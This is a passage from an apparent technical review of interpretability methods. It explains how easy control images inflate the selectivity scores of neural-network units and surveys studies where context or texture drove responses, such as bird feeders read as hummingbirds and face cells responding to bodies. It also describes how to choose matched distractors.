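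A hidden unit in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, shows what an inflated score can look like when nobody knows the true effect. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded its activations on about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. They also computed a selectivity index from the average activation on monarchs, $\mu_A$, and on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

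$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The unit's index was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Yet its activation was exactly 0 for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and the other monarchs were spread over the whole range of activations. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarch photographs than in others.

The index is high partly because the comparison is easy. The unit stayed at 0 for about 83 per cent of all the photographs, which keeps $\mu_{\neg A}$ very small. The hypothetical pasture-only unit averages 3 × 0.90 = 2.7 on sheep pictures and 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on random controls, which gives an index of 2.55 / 2.85 ≈ 0.89. So a unit can have an index around 0.9 without responding to the described concept at all. Gale and colleagues didn't test the monarch unit on near misses, such as the same flowers without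 a butterfly, so we don't know which features drive it.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A new diagnostic test looks more specific than it is if the comparison group consists of very healthy people, because none of them has another illness that resembles the disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of 184 studies found that designs with separately recruited patients and controls overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold. These designs also tend to recruit unusually sick patients, so the overestimate reflects easy targets as well as easy controls.

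The image-recognition benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of negative images can matter. It tests detectors that should accept pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and reject everything else. Each detector's threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of pictures from those classes, and its score is the percentage of negative images it wrongly accepts. Among the same 21 detectors, the lowest score ranged from 1.2 to 48.2 per cent across eleven existing negative sets, and was 65.0 per cent on the new set. A score of 1.2 per cent therefore means very little unless the reader knows which negative images were used.

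### Why more random photographs don't help

Enlarging the control set is a weak way to expose the pasture-only unit. A set of 50,000 photographs should include some empty fields, but the other photographs dilute their effect.

The AUC is an average over pairs, so it splits exactly. If a share $q$ of the controls are near misses and the rest are easy,

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{easy}} + q\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{hard}}$$

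Suppose one random photograph in 200 is a near miss, so $q$ is 0.5 per cent. Good near misses are rarer than photographs that just have some grass in them. Suppose also that the unit separates the targets from the easy controls with an AUC of 0.99 but can't separate them from the near misses at all, with an AUC of 0.50. The overall AUC is then 0.995 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.50 ≈ 0.988.

A complete failure on the most informative controls lowers the score by only about 0.002. Even if every near miss activated the unit more than every target, the score would only drop to 0.985. The standardised mean difference is a little more sensitive, because near misses that activate the unit also increase the spread of the controls. With normal noise, it would fall from about 3.3 to 3.2. Both changes are too small to cast doubt on the description.

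A small control set may also leave out the hard comparison altogether. If 0.5 per cent of photographs are near misses, a random set of 50 has a 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78 per cent chance of containing none. A set needs about 600 photographs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

With 50,000 photographs there would be about 250 near misses, but their share would still be 0.5 per cent and the expected AUC would still be 0.988. The additional photographs would only make the estimate more precise. Searching the collection for the 250 near misses and scoring them separately does help.

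The same arithmetic affects other summary scores. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activity of language models. In some models, nearly all the variance lies along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. As in the dilution formula, the total error is a weighted average, here of the error along that direction and the error everywhere else. For one model, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the easy direction from the calculation exposed the problem, which collecting more activations would not have done.

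### Choosing the description with the highest score

The calculations so far assume that the description was fixed before the test. Many methods instead try several descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. This makes them more likely to choose a description whose images include surroundings the unit responds to.

If every candidate description $d$ faces the same controls, the average activation on the controls is the same constant for all of them. The ranking by mean difference then depends only on the images made from each description:

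$$b_C\,P(C\mid d) + b_F\,P(F\mid d)$$

A prompt's score rises with the share of its images that show pasture, whether or not the prompt mentions pasture. In principle, this can help a researcher searching for the right prompt. For the pasture-only unit, pictures of "green pasture" would average 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 and pictures of "sheep" only 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the correct description should score higher, provided that someone proposes it.

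The margin is small, however. With five pictures per candidate, as in Zaigrajew and colleagues' search, "sheep" would rank above "green pasture" in about 35 per cent of attempts.

More pictures would fix that, but they wouldn't fix the problem that arises when the unit responds to several parts of a scene. Suppose its response rises by 2 for grass, by 1.5 for a fence and not at all for a sheep. The shares below are also invented.

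| Prompt | Pictures with grass | Pictures with a fence | Expected activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green pasture" | 100% | 10% | 2.15 |
| "sheep" | 90% | 50% | 2.55 |
| "sheep by a fence in a green pasture" | 100% | 100% | 3.50 |

"Sheep" scores higher than "green pasture" no matter how many images are generated, because image generators, like photographers, tend to put sheep near fences. The long prompt scores higher than both. It describes images that do activate the unit strongly, but it names an animal that doesn't affect the activation, and it covers a much narrower range of images than the unit responds to.

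A score based only on target images cannot penalise a description for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues make a similar point about precision, the share of a description's matching images that activate the unit. In their pets example, "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, just like the correct description, "pet".

Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favors lucky candidates. If ten candidates are equally good and each is scored on five pictures, noise alone makes the best observed average too high by about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise in a single picture's score. Scoring the winner on fresh pictures removes this error but not the error from context, since a new batch of pictures from the prompt "sheep" will show as much grass and as many fences as the first.

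Real searches show signs of selecting for the score rather than for a better description. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their full search with a version that kept the best of its initial class names. The full search raised the average AUC on CoSy from 0.90 to 0.95, and AUC increased for all six combinations of network and training data. The average correlation between predicted and real activations on ordinary photographs barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047, and it fell for three of the six combinations. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this difference to their search score, which resembles CoSy's measures and is only weakly related to the correlation. Context in the generated pictures could also contribute, but they didn't measure it.

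Kopf and colleagues warn that a test based on AUC may favour INVERT, which uses AUC to pick a dataset label. In their comparison on an ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect on AUC but lower on the standardised mean difference (4.62 against 4.98).

Easy controls can distort a unit if it is a learned direction. Researchers often find a "sheep direction" by fitting a linear classifier that separates the network's activity on sheep pictures from its activity on others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a classifier can rely on correlated features even if the concept's own features would give 100 per cent accuracy. Their experiments used text models, but the proof concerns only the classifier's geometry.

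The proof is about classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate represents sheep and the second represents their context, pasture, with sheep pictures at (1, 1) and random controls at (−1, −1). A classifier that uses only the sheep coordinate has a margin of 1. One that uses both equally has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the fitting procedure selects it.

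If the researcher adds empty fields at (−1, 1) to the controls, the best classifier uses the sheep coordinate alone. Near misses are therefore useful for fitting a direction as well as testing it.

### Limits of the additive model

Real units don't simply add up their inputs. Many networks set negative values to zero, so a feature can matter in one picture and have no visible effect in another. Suppose a unit adds 3 for a sheep and 1.5 for pasture, subtracts 2, and sets anything negative to zero:

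| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sheep in a pasture | 2.5 |
| Sheep on concrete | 1.0 |
| Empty pasture | 0 |
| Typewriter | 0 |

Pasture raises the unit's activation on sheep pictures from 1.0 to 2.5, but an empty pasture produces the same activation as the typewriter. A researcher who tested only that near miss would wrongly conclude that pasture is irrelevant. Because the contribution of pasture depends on what else is in the picture, $b_F$ has no single value for this unit. A unit that needs both features is the extreme case, and recognising it requires a crossed design.

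Activations can also have an upper limit. In the most unbalanced of Goyal and colleagues' bar datasets, colour and orientation nearly always agreed, and the plain difference reached 1.00, the highest value the output allows, although the true effect of colour was 0.58. A larger effect could not have raised the plain difference further, so the difference gave almost no information about the size of the effect.

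Treating pasture as either present or absent also ignores how much grass each image shows. If the sheep pictures show a wide meadow and the "matched" controls show a strip of lawn, both sets have the same share of images with grass, but a unit that responds to the amount of grass would still favour the sheep pictures.

The main result barely depends on the assumption of normal noise. If every picture with pasture activated the pasture-only unit more than every picture without it, the AUC against random controls would be 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93, close to the 0.91 calculated with normal noise. The inflation comes from the difference in how often pasture appears in the two image sets.

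### Controls that contain the concept

Harder controls can make a unit look less specific than it is. Suppose a researcher collects pictures of fields without sheep as controls, but misses a sheep in the distance in some of them. A unit that detects sheep will correctly respond to those pictures, and the test will count the responses as false positives.

If a share $r$ of the controls contain the concept as clearly as the targets do, a unit that responds only to the concept can do no better than chance on them. Its AUC becomes

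$$(1-r)\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} + r\cdot 0.5$$

With 20 per cent contamination, the sheep-only unit's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84. The loss is $r(\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - 0.5)$, where $r$ is the contamination rate, so the units that detect the concept best lose the most. A unit with a clean AUC of 0.70 would lose only 0.04.

Some published image sets are this contaminated. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of a dozen sets that researchers were using as examples of images outside the ImageNet classes. In the worst set, a collection of scenes, 59.5 per cent of the images showed something from an ImageNet class. Some of the errors came from category names, such as "hayfield" in a test where "hay" was a target class. Others came from what the pictures happened to show, such as plates in pictures of table knives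 and, often, zebras in pictures of the texture "striped". With 59.5 per cent contamination, the sheep-only unit's AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.67, and a researcher might well reject a correct description.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, measured false-positive rates fell by up to 33 percentage points. On the two worst sets, a detector based on distances in the network's feature space improved more than a simple one based on the network's confidence. In one of their examples, a strong network recognised a pole, which was a target class, beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a false alarm. A weaker network missed the pole, and the benchmark scored that mistake as correct.

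Contaminated control sets complicate the results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The best score on the hardest of the eleven existing sets was 48.2 per cent, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 32.1 per cent of the sampled images in that set belonged to a target class. Even an ideal detector would accept about 95 per cent of those images, and so would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 30 per cent. A low score against hard controls can therefore mean that the unit is not specific or that the controls contain target-class images.

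Near misses are more prone to this problem than random photographs, because the more a picture resembles the concept, the more likely it is to contain it. Automatic filtering only partly solves the problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a program that could reliably filter a challenging set would already have to solve the task the set is meant to test, so they inspected all 5,879 images in their replacement set by eye.

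## Documented cases in which context or texture drove the response

The pasture-only unit is a made-up example, but researchers have found features and class scores in real networks that behave much like it. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet classifiers, where the class name defines what a score should respond to.

### Sorting a network's features by hand

A network could recognise a drake, a male duck, by its head, its plumage or the water around it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to sort such features into "core" features, which are always part of the object, and "spurious" ones, which tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it.

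1. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. People can often recognise what the units in the last hidden layer of such a "robust" network respond to.
2. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the class score, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit.
3. For each pair, five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated the unit most, with heatmaps of the active regions. They decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority view counted.

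The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and these were spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the same image regions. They added random noise to one region at a time rather than blacking it out, because a blacked-out region would look unlike anything in the training data and could cause errors for that reason alone. The network's accuracy on drakes was 95.4 per cent. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

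These figures don't show that the network ignores the duck, because the rest of the bird is still visible when the noise is on the head. The heatmaps are also imprecise. A follow-up paper, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), shows a background mask that also covers much of the object, so some of the damage attributed to the surroundings may be damage to the object.

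The follow-up therefore enlarges the core mask and treats everything outside it as surroundings. Let $a_C$ be the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The measure of how much a network relies on the object is

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The score is the gap between the two accuracies divided by the largest gap possible for their average, so a network doesn't score high just for tolerating noise. For a ResNet-50 with accuracies of 52 and 12 per cent, the score is 0.40/0.64 ≈ 0.62. Among 42 existing networks, the convolutional ones averaged 0.41 and the transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, averaged 0.23.

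Random controls would probably not have revealed that the drake score depends heavily on water. Most random photographs contain no water, so the score would still separate drakes from nearly all of them. Finding the problem took heatmaps and targeted noise, which work only if the accompanying feature, here water, occupies its own part of the picture.

### Photographs of the surroundings without the object

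A more direct test uses real photographs that show the accompanying feature without the class object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spurious ImageNet, a set of such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes.

To find the features, they split each class score into a sum of contributions from different directions in the last hidden layer. They chose the directions by principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a class's training images differ. One direction for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15 per cent of that class's training photographs. One person inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

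Neuhaus and colleagues then ranked the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by how strongly they activated each of 100 chosen directions. For each direction, they kept 75 photographs where two people agreed that the feature was present and the object absent, but at least two of four classifiers still predicted the object's class. The classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird". Graffiti is closer to texture than to background, since it normally covers the surface of the freight car itself.

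A network's score is the AUC for separating real test photographs of the class from the 75 photographs without the object, averaged over the 100 classes.

| Network | Training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
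| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

The output units that Kopf and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 for their true class names, with random photographs as controls. The networks and target images differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is in the direction the two-feature model predicts. Training on more classes helps, partly because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus.

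The set includes only photographs of bird feeders that two networks had already misclassified, so it exaggerates how often an ordinary feeder causes this mistake. The robust ResNet-50 was also used for the ranking, which probably explains some of its low score. ConvNeXt-L's score may also be lower because a smaller version of it was one of the four classifiers. That could be why the transformer ViT-B does better than ConvNeXt-L here when both are trained only on the 1,000 classes, although transformers did worse in the noise test. In any case, how networks rank by reliance on context depends on the test.

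Hard photographs are useful for testing a single description. A researcher who suspects that a hidden unit detects hummingbirds can run these 75 distractors through the network instead of making new ones. If the unit stays inactive, that is evidence against the idea that it responds to feeders or red flowers.

Random controls would almost certainly not have revealed the feeder's effect. In the ImageNet training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs of hummingbirds, and the validation photographs probably follow the same pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Held-out images often share the training set's accidental correlations, so a network that relies on them still scores well. Examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag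 in the corner of the picture and networks that classified images as cancerous from a laboratory's staining pattern.

Neuhaus and colleagues checked 625 OpenImages photographs for "hummingbird". All four networks misclassified 77 of them as hummingbirds, and many of those 77 showed red flowers rather than feeders. A random draw of 50,000 of the 9 million OpenImages photographs would contain on average 0.4 of the 77, so random sampling would hardly help to find them.

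The "fireboat" score responds to jets of water, which also appear in photographs of fountains. Because "fountain" is an ImageNet class, the validation set has 50 fountain photographs, many of them potential near misses. They are too few to change the AUC noticeably, so a researcher would find them only by looking at the controls with the highest activations.

### Swapping the background

Photographs of the surroundings without the object can show whether context triggers a response, but not how much context matters when the object is present. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

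The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on just the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

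The effect of the background is the difference between the second and third rows, 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing the original photographs with the random backgrounds would have put it at about 20 points for both. For the ImageNet network, most of that loss already appears when the new background comes from the right class, so that part is probably due to the cutting and pasting. The second row controls for the editing, just as a generated typewriter can control for the look of generated images.

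Some backgrounds have much larger effects than the average. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds caused this error far less often. A researcher who uses only a handful of matched distractors could therefore miss the problem by chance, even if each one shows the right type of scene. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the original nine-class photographs needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the test images correctly. They could not have measured this dependence with random photographs, because the object and the background both change from one photograph to the next.

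More accurate networks tended to handle swapped backgrounds better, although they were also better at predicting the class from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as progress because networks can use context without being so easily misled by it.

### Results for newer models

Newer systems that take both images and text still show the effect. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o-mini and the more recent Qwen-3.5-9B. One of their three image collections uses the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet, but not the same photographs. The other two are Hard ImageNet, chosen for its misleading context, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

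Hosseini and colleagues use GPT-4 to propose up to 32 things that often accompany an object, and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each thing appears. They then ask the model under test whether the object is present. In a crossed design, they compare its answers for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs, both with and without the object.

Their fire-hydrant example compares matched and random controls. Llama-3.2 recognised a hydrant in 96 per cent of street scenes but in only 83 per cent of scenes in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it falsely detected one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. Testing only on random images would therefore have underestimated the false-alarm rate on streets sevenfold.

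On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0 to 67.6 per cent when the accompanying feature was absent. Such gaps are close to a worst case because Hosseini and colleagues kept the feature with the largest gap for each object, which also favours estimates inflated by chance. However, they compared the gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them. They also found significant effects in all five models and in the image-processing component alone, so the language component isn't the only source of the problem.

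*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) adds 124 validated patterns of this kind for models that answer questions about images. Training on synthetic examples of some patterns made models more resistant to others they had not seen. All these results concern whole models' answers, and most of the models tested are small or date from 2024, so the results give little evidence of how often a hidden unit in a current leading model responds to context.

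### Face cells that respond to bodies

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with "face cells", neurons in the monkey brain that respond much more to faces than to other objects. Most earlier studies had shown one isolated object at a time. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from two macaques and at first got the usual result. In the main region they studied, the cells responded several times as strongly to faces as to bodies.

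They then showed large natural scenes, shifted so that different parts fell on the small area of the visual field that the cells respond to. The cells responded where a face should have been, even if a mask, a basket or a paper bag covered it. To check that the body was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues pasted the same object into a picture twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The response was stronger above the body. A further experiment, with and without bodies, amounts to a crossed design:

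| Shown to the cells | No body below | Body below |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Strong response | Equally strong response |
| Other object | No response | Clear response |

The body affects the response only in the bottom row. A researcher who tested only faces would see no effect, presumably because the response was already near its ceiling.

Arcaro and colleagues moved and rotated headless bodies and found that face-selective neurons responded most when the missing head would have been in the centre, where a face is normally shown, largely regardless of which way up the body was. Earlier studies did not reveal this because they had placed the headless body itself in the centre. Random objects on a blank background could not have revealed it either. For vision units, this suggests that a distractor should keep the accompanying feature, such as the body, in its usual position relative to the missing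 object.

*The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex* reports a similar pattern in people. Three face-selective regions responded more to a blurred-out face with a suitable body than to objects. When the body cues were in the wrong arrangement, only one of the three still did.

Arcaro and colleagues also examined AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Pictures of faces and pictures of headless bodies produced similar activity patterns in its deep layers, although nobody had trained it to recognise either. An untrained copy showed no such similarity. Faces and bodies appear together in training photographs, which is probably enough to link them.

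A different experiment asked whether face cells need anything that looks like a face. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used a program that generates images, records a neuron's response and gradually changes the images to increase it. The resulting images activated face cells as strongly as photographs of faces did. People then rated how face-like the images were, from 1 to 5:

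- Photographs of faces averaged 4.9.
- Images made for face cells averaged 1.6.
- Images made for other cells averaged 1.4.
- Photographs of other objects averaged 1.2.

The generator can't produce realistic photographs, so its style might explain the low ratings. But real faces redrawn in that style still averaged 3.1. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features common in faces rather than to faces as a category.

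Across natural images, the cells' responses rose with the face rating, with an average correlation of 0.44, so more photographs would have supported the simpler description. The counterexamples came from a search for images that activate the cell, whether or not they looked like faces. Unlike a matched distractor, which tests a rival explanation someone has already proposed, such a search can find one that nobody has thought of.

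### How common the error is

These cases show that the error occurs, but they don't measure how often descriptions of units are wrong in this way. Most of the researchers were looking for context effects, and several selected the images or features that showed them most clearly.

Singla and colleagues extended the sorting to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their results come closest to giving a rate. Crowd workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs (12.6 per cent) to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such pair. Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter standard because they wanted features that could trigger the class on their own. They found 322 such features among the 10,000 directions they inspected, or about 3 per cent.

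Neither figure is an error rate for descriptions. One unit in the data of Singla and colleagues seems to respond to mountains. The workers judged it spurious for alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for three classes of landscape. "Mountain" would correctly describe the unit in all six cases, so counting spurious pairs can overstate how often descriptions are wrong. The count can also be too low, because workers counted a unit as core if it focused on any part of the object. A unit that responds to woolly texture would count as a core feature of sheep, even if it responded just as strongly to a rug.

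Both counts also come from the features that matter most to each class in robust ResNet-50 networks. To estimate a rate for descriptions, researchers would have to draw units at random, describe them with a fixed method and test each description against matched distractors, which none of these studies did.

Automated audits could at least reduce the work of sorting. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each unit's top images to the relevant region, which should remove some of the background, and convert them into a vector with a model such as CLIP. They compare this vector with vectors for concepts that a person has listed as valid or spurious for the task, and flag units that match neither list as unexpected. But the audit still relies on the images that activate the unit most, so if the cropped region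 contains both wool and sheep, the audit can't show which of them activates the unit.

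## Choosing matched distractors

Researchers discovered that a hummingbird score responds to bird feeders, and that face cells respond to bodies, by using images for which two explanations predicted different results. An empty pasture is likewise a useful control for the hypothetical sheep unit because it should activate a pasture unit but not a sheep unit. A typewriter should activate neither and another sheep in a pasture should activate both, so those pictures can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

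Choosing a matched distractor therefore starts with writing down the rival description.

### Images on which two explanations disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, expressed this principle as a formula. They wanted to know which of several neural networks recognises images most like people do. Accurate networks give the same answer for nearly all ordinary test images, so these images rarely distinguish them. For instance, owners usually photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera in the image, and test photographs from the same sources would not reveal this.

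Golan and colleagues therefore made images on which two networks strongly disagree. Suppose network A should see a 7 in an image $x$ and network B a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being present, the image's score is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is high only if all four numbers are high. If they are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. The program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the score. A usable image must score at least 0.75. A person's answer can't match both networks, so at least one of them must be wrong about the image.

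Both networks can also be wrong. Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, the images often looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both.

A similar score works for descriptions. A person or a model that matches images with text judges the probability $p_S$ that an image shows a sheep and the probability $p_P$ that it shows pasture. An image that should activate a pasture unit but not a sheep unit has a high value of $\min\{p_P, 1-p_S\}$, and an image that should do the reverse has a high value of $\min\{p_S, 1-p_P\}$. The ratings in this table are invented.

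| Image | $p_S$ | $p_P$ | $\min\{p_P, 1-p_S\}$ | $\min\{p_S, 1-p_P\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sheep in a pasture | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Empty pasture | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Sheep on concrete | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

A researcher could rank a large collection of photographs by each of the last two columns and keep the top images, without looking at the unit's activations. If the unit stays inactive on both the empty pastures and the sheep on concrete, neither description is right as it stands. The unit may respond only when both features are present, or it may respond to something nobody has described yet.

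### Types of distractor

Most rivals to a description of an object fall into a few groups, and each group calls for its own kind of image.

| Type | Example for the hypothetical sheep unit | Rival description |
|---|---|---|
| Context without the concept | The same field and fence with no sheep | "pasture" |
| Concept in another context | A sheep on a concrete floor | "sheep in a pasture" |
| Sibling category | A goat in the same field | "farm animal" |
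| Same texture or colour on another object | A cream-coloured wool rug | "wool" |
| Same parts arranged differently | A sheep picture cut into squares and shuffled | "patches of wool and grass" |

If the "sheep" hypothesis is correct, the sheep on concrete should activate the unit and the other four images should not. The sheep on concrete is therefore a difficult target image, and averaging it with the distractors would make the result impossible to interpret.

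The list of distractors depends on the unit's description. For a unit described as "striped", the sibling categories are other patterns, such as checks and dots, and the context is objects that usually have stripes. A researcher would test a plain shirt and a zebra-shaped silhouette as well as a striped wall.

Research on textures provides a carefully controlled relative of the shuffled picture. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, showed a version of AlexNet 225 artificial textures and 225 noise images. Each noise image had the same amounts of coarse and fine detail as a texture, but in a scrambled arrangement. For each unit they compared the response to textures, $r_{na}$, with the response to noise, $r_{no}$:

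$$M = \frac{r_{na}-r_{no}}{r_{na}+r_{no}}$$

The average index was −0.04 in the network's first layer and 0.18 in its second. An index of 0.18 means the response to textures is about 1.4 times the response to noise. In recordings from monkeys, the index rises similarly, from about 0 in the first visual area of the cortex to about 0.12 in the second. When Laskar and colleagues replaced the learned weights of both layers with random ones, both averages were close to 0.

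The textures and the noise contain the same amounts of detail, so the second layer's preference must depend on how the detail is arranged. Random photographs could not have shown this, because they differ from textures in both the amounts of detail and its arrangement. To test whether the sheep's shape matters in a sheep picture, a researcher would have to scramble only the sheep, because scrambling the whole picture would also destroy the pasture.

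### Where rival descriptions come from

The images that activate a unit most are the obvious source of rival explanations, because any feature they share could be driving the unit. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, a method that describes these shared features in words. It crops each top image to the region that activates the unit and uses CLIP to find the five best-fitting captions in a collection of 400 million. To score a word, it measures the similarity between each image and the best-fitting caption that contains the word, then averages over the images.

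One unit's top images showed komondors, dogs with long, corded white coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The most specific words came last, so a program that reported only the top word would have labeled this a unit for white things. The full list is still useful as a set of rival explanations of what the unit responds to, and it suggests testing a white cat, a black Labrador, a Highland cow and a mop.

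Short captions tend to leave out the background, so someone reading the caption "a sheep" might not think to test a field without one. Lad and colleagues instead asked Gemini 3.0 Pro for captions detailed enough to recreate each picture, including colours, materials, lighting and the positions of objects. For each monkey neuron, Gemini then compared the captions of the 15 most activating photographs with those of the 15 least activating ones.

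The least activating photographs are informative only if the neuron is normally somewhat active, so that an image can suppress it. Lad and colleagues left these photographs out for neurons that were silent most of the time. Many units in artificial networks are also inactive most of the time. If a unit's activation is exactly 0 on 80 per cent of photographs, there is no meaningful way to pick the 15 that activate it least.

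Co-occurrence counts are another source if the researcher has a collection of labelled or captioned photographs. In the two-feature model, the error from a co-occurring feature grows with the difference between its frequency in the targets and in the controls, so the features with the largest differences deserve attention first. These frequencies are invented:

| Feature | In sheep pictures | In all photographs | Ratio | Difference |
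|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 40% | 4% | 10 | 36 points |
| Sky | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 20 points |
| Shepherd's crook | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 2 points |

Ranking by ratio would put the crook first, even though 98 per cent of sheep pictures have no crook. Crooks could therefore account for very little of the unit's average response to sheep pictures, even if they activated it strongly.

Counts cover only features that somebody has labelled. Language models can suggest others without labelled photographs, as GPT-4 did for Hosseini and colleagues. But they tend to suggest familiar associations, so they probably won't suggest a feature that people rarely connect with sheep, even if the unit responds to it. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* did worse on test models with reversed stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly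 to aprons on men, than on models with the usual stereotypes.

### Similar images that don't activate the unit

A program can also look for pictures that closely resemble a unit's top images but activate it only weakly. Whatever the two groups share can't be enough to activate the unit strongly, so the difference between them points to a better description. FALCON was an early method to use such pictures.

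To find them, FALCON uses the tested network's own activity. Write $h_j$ for the list of activations that image $j$ produces in a layer, scaled to length 1. For unit $i$, the program averages these lists over the unit's top images, leaving out unit $i$ itself, and calls the result $h_\mu$. It keeps image $j$ as a contrast image if

$$h_{ji} < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad h_{j,\text{rest}}\cdot h_\mu \ge 0.7$$

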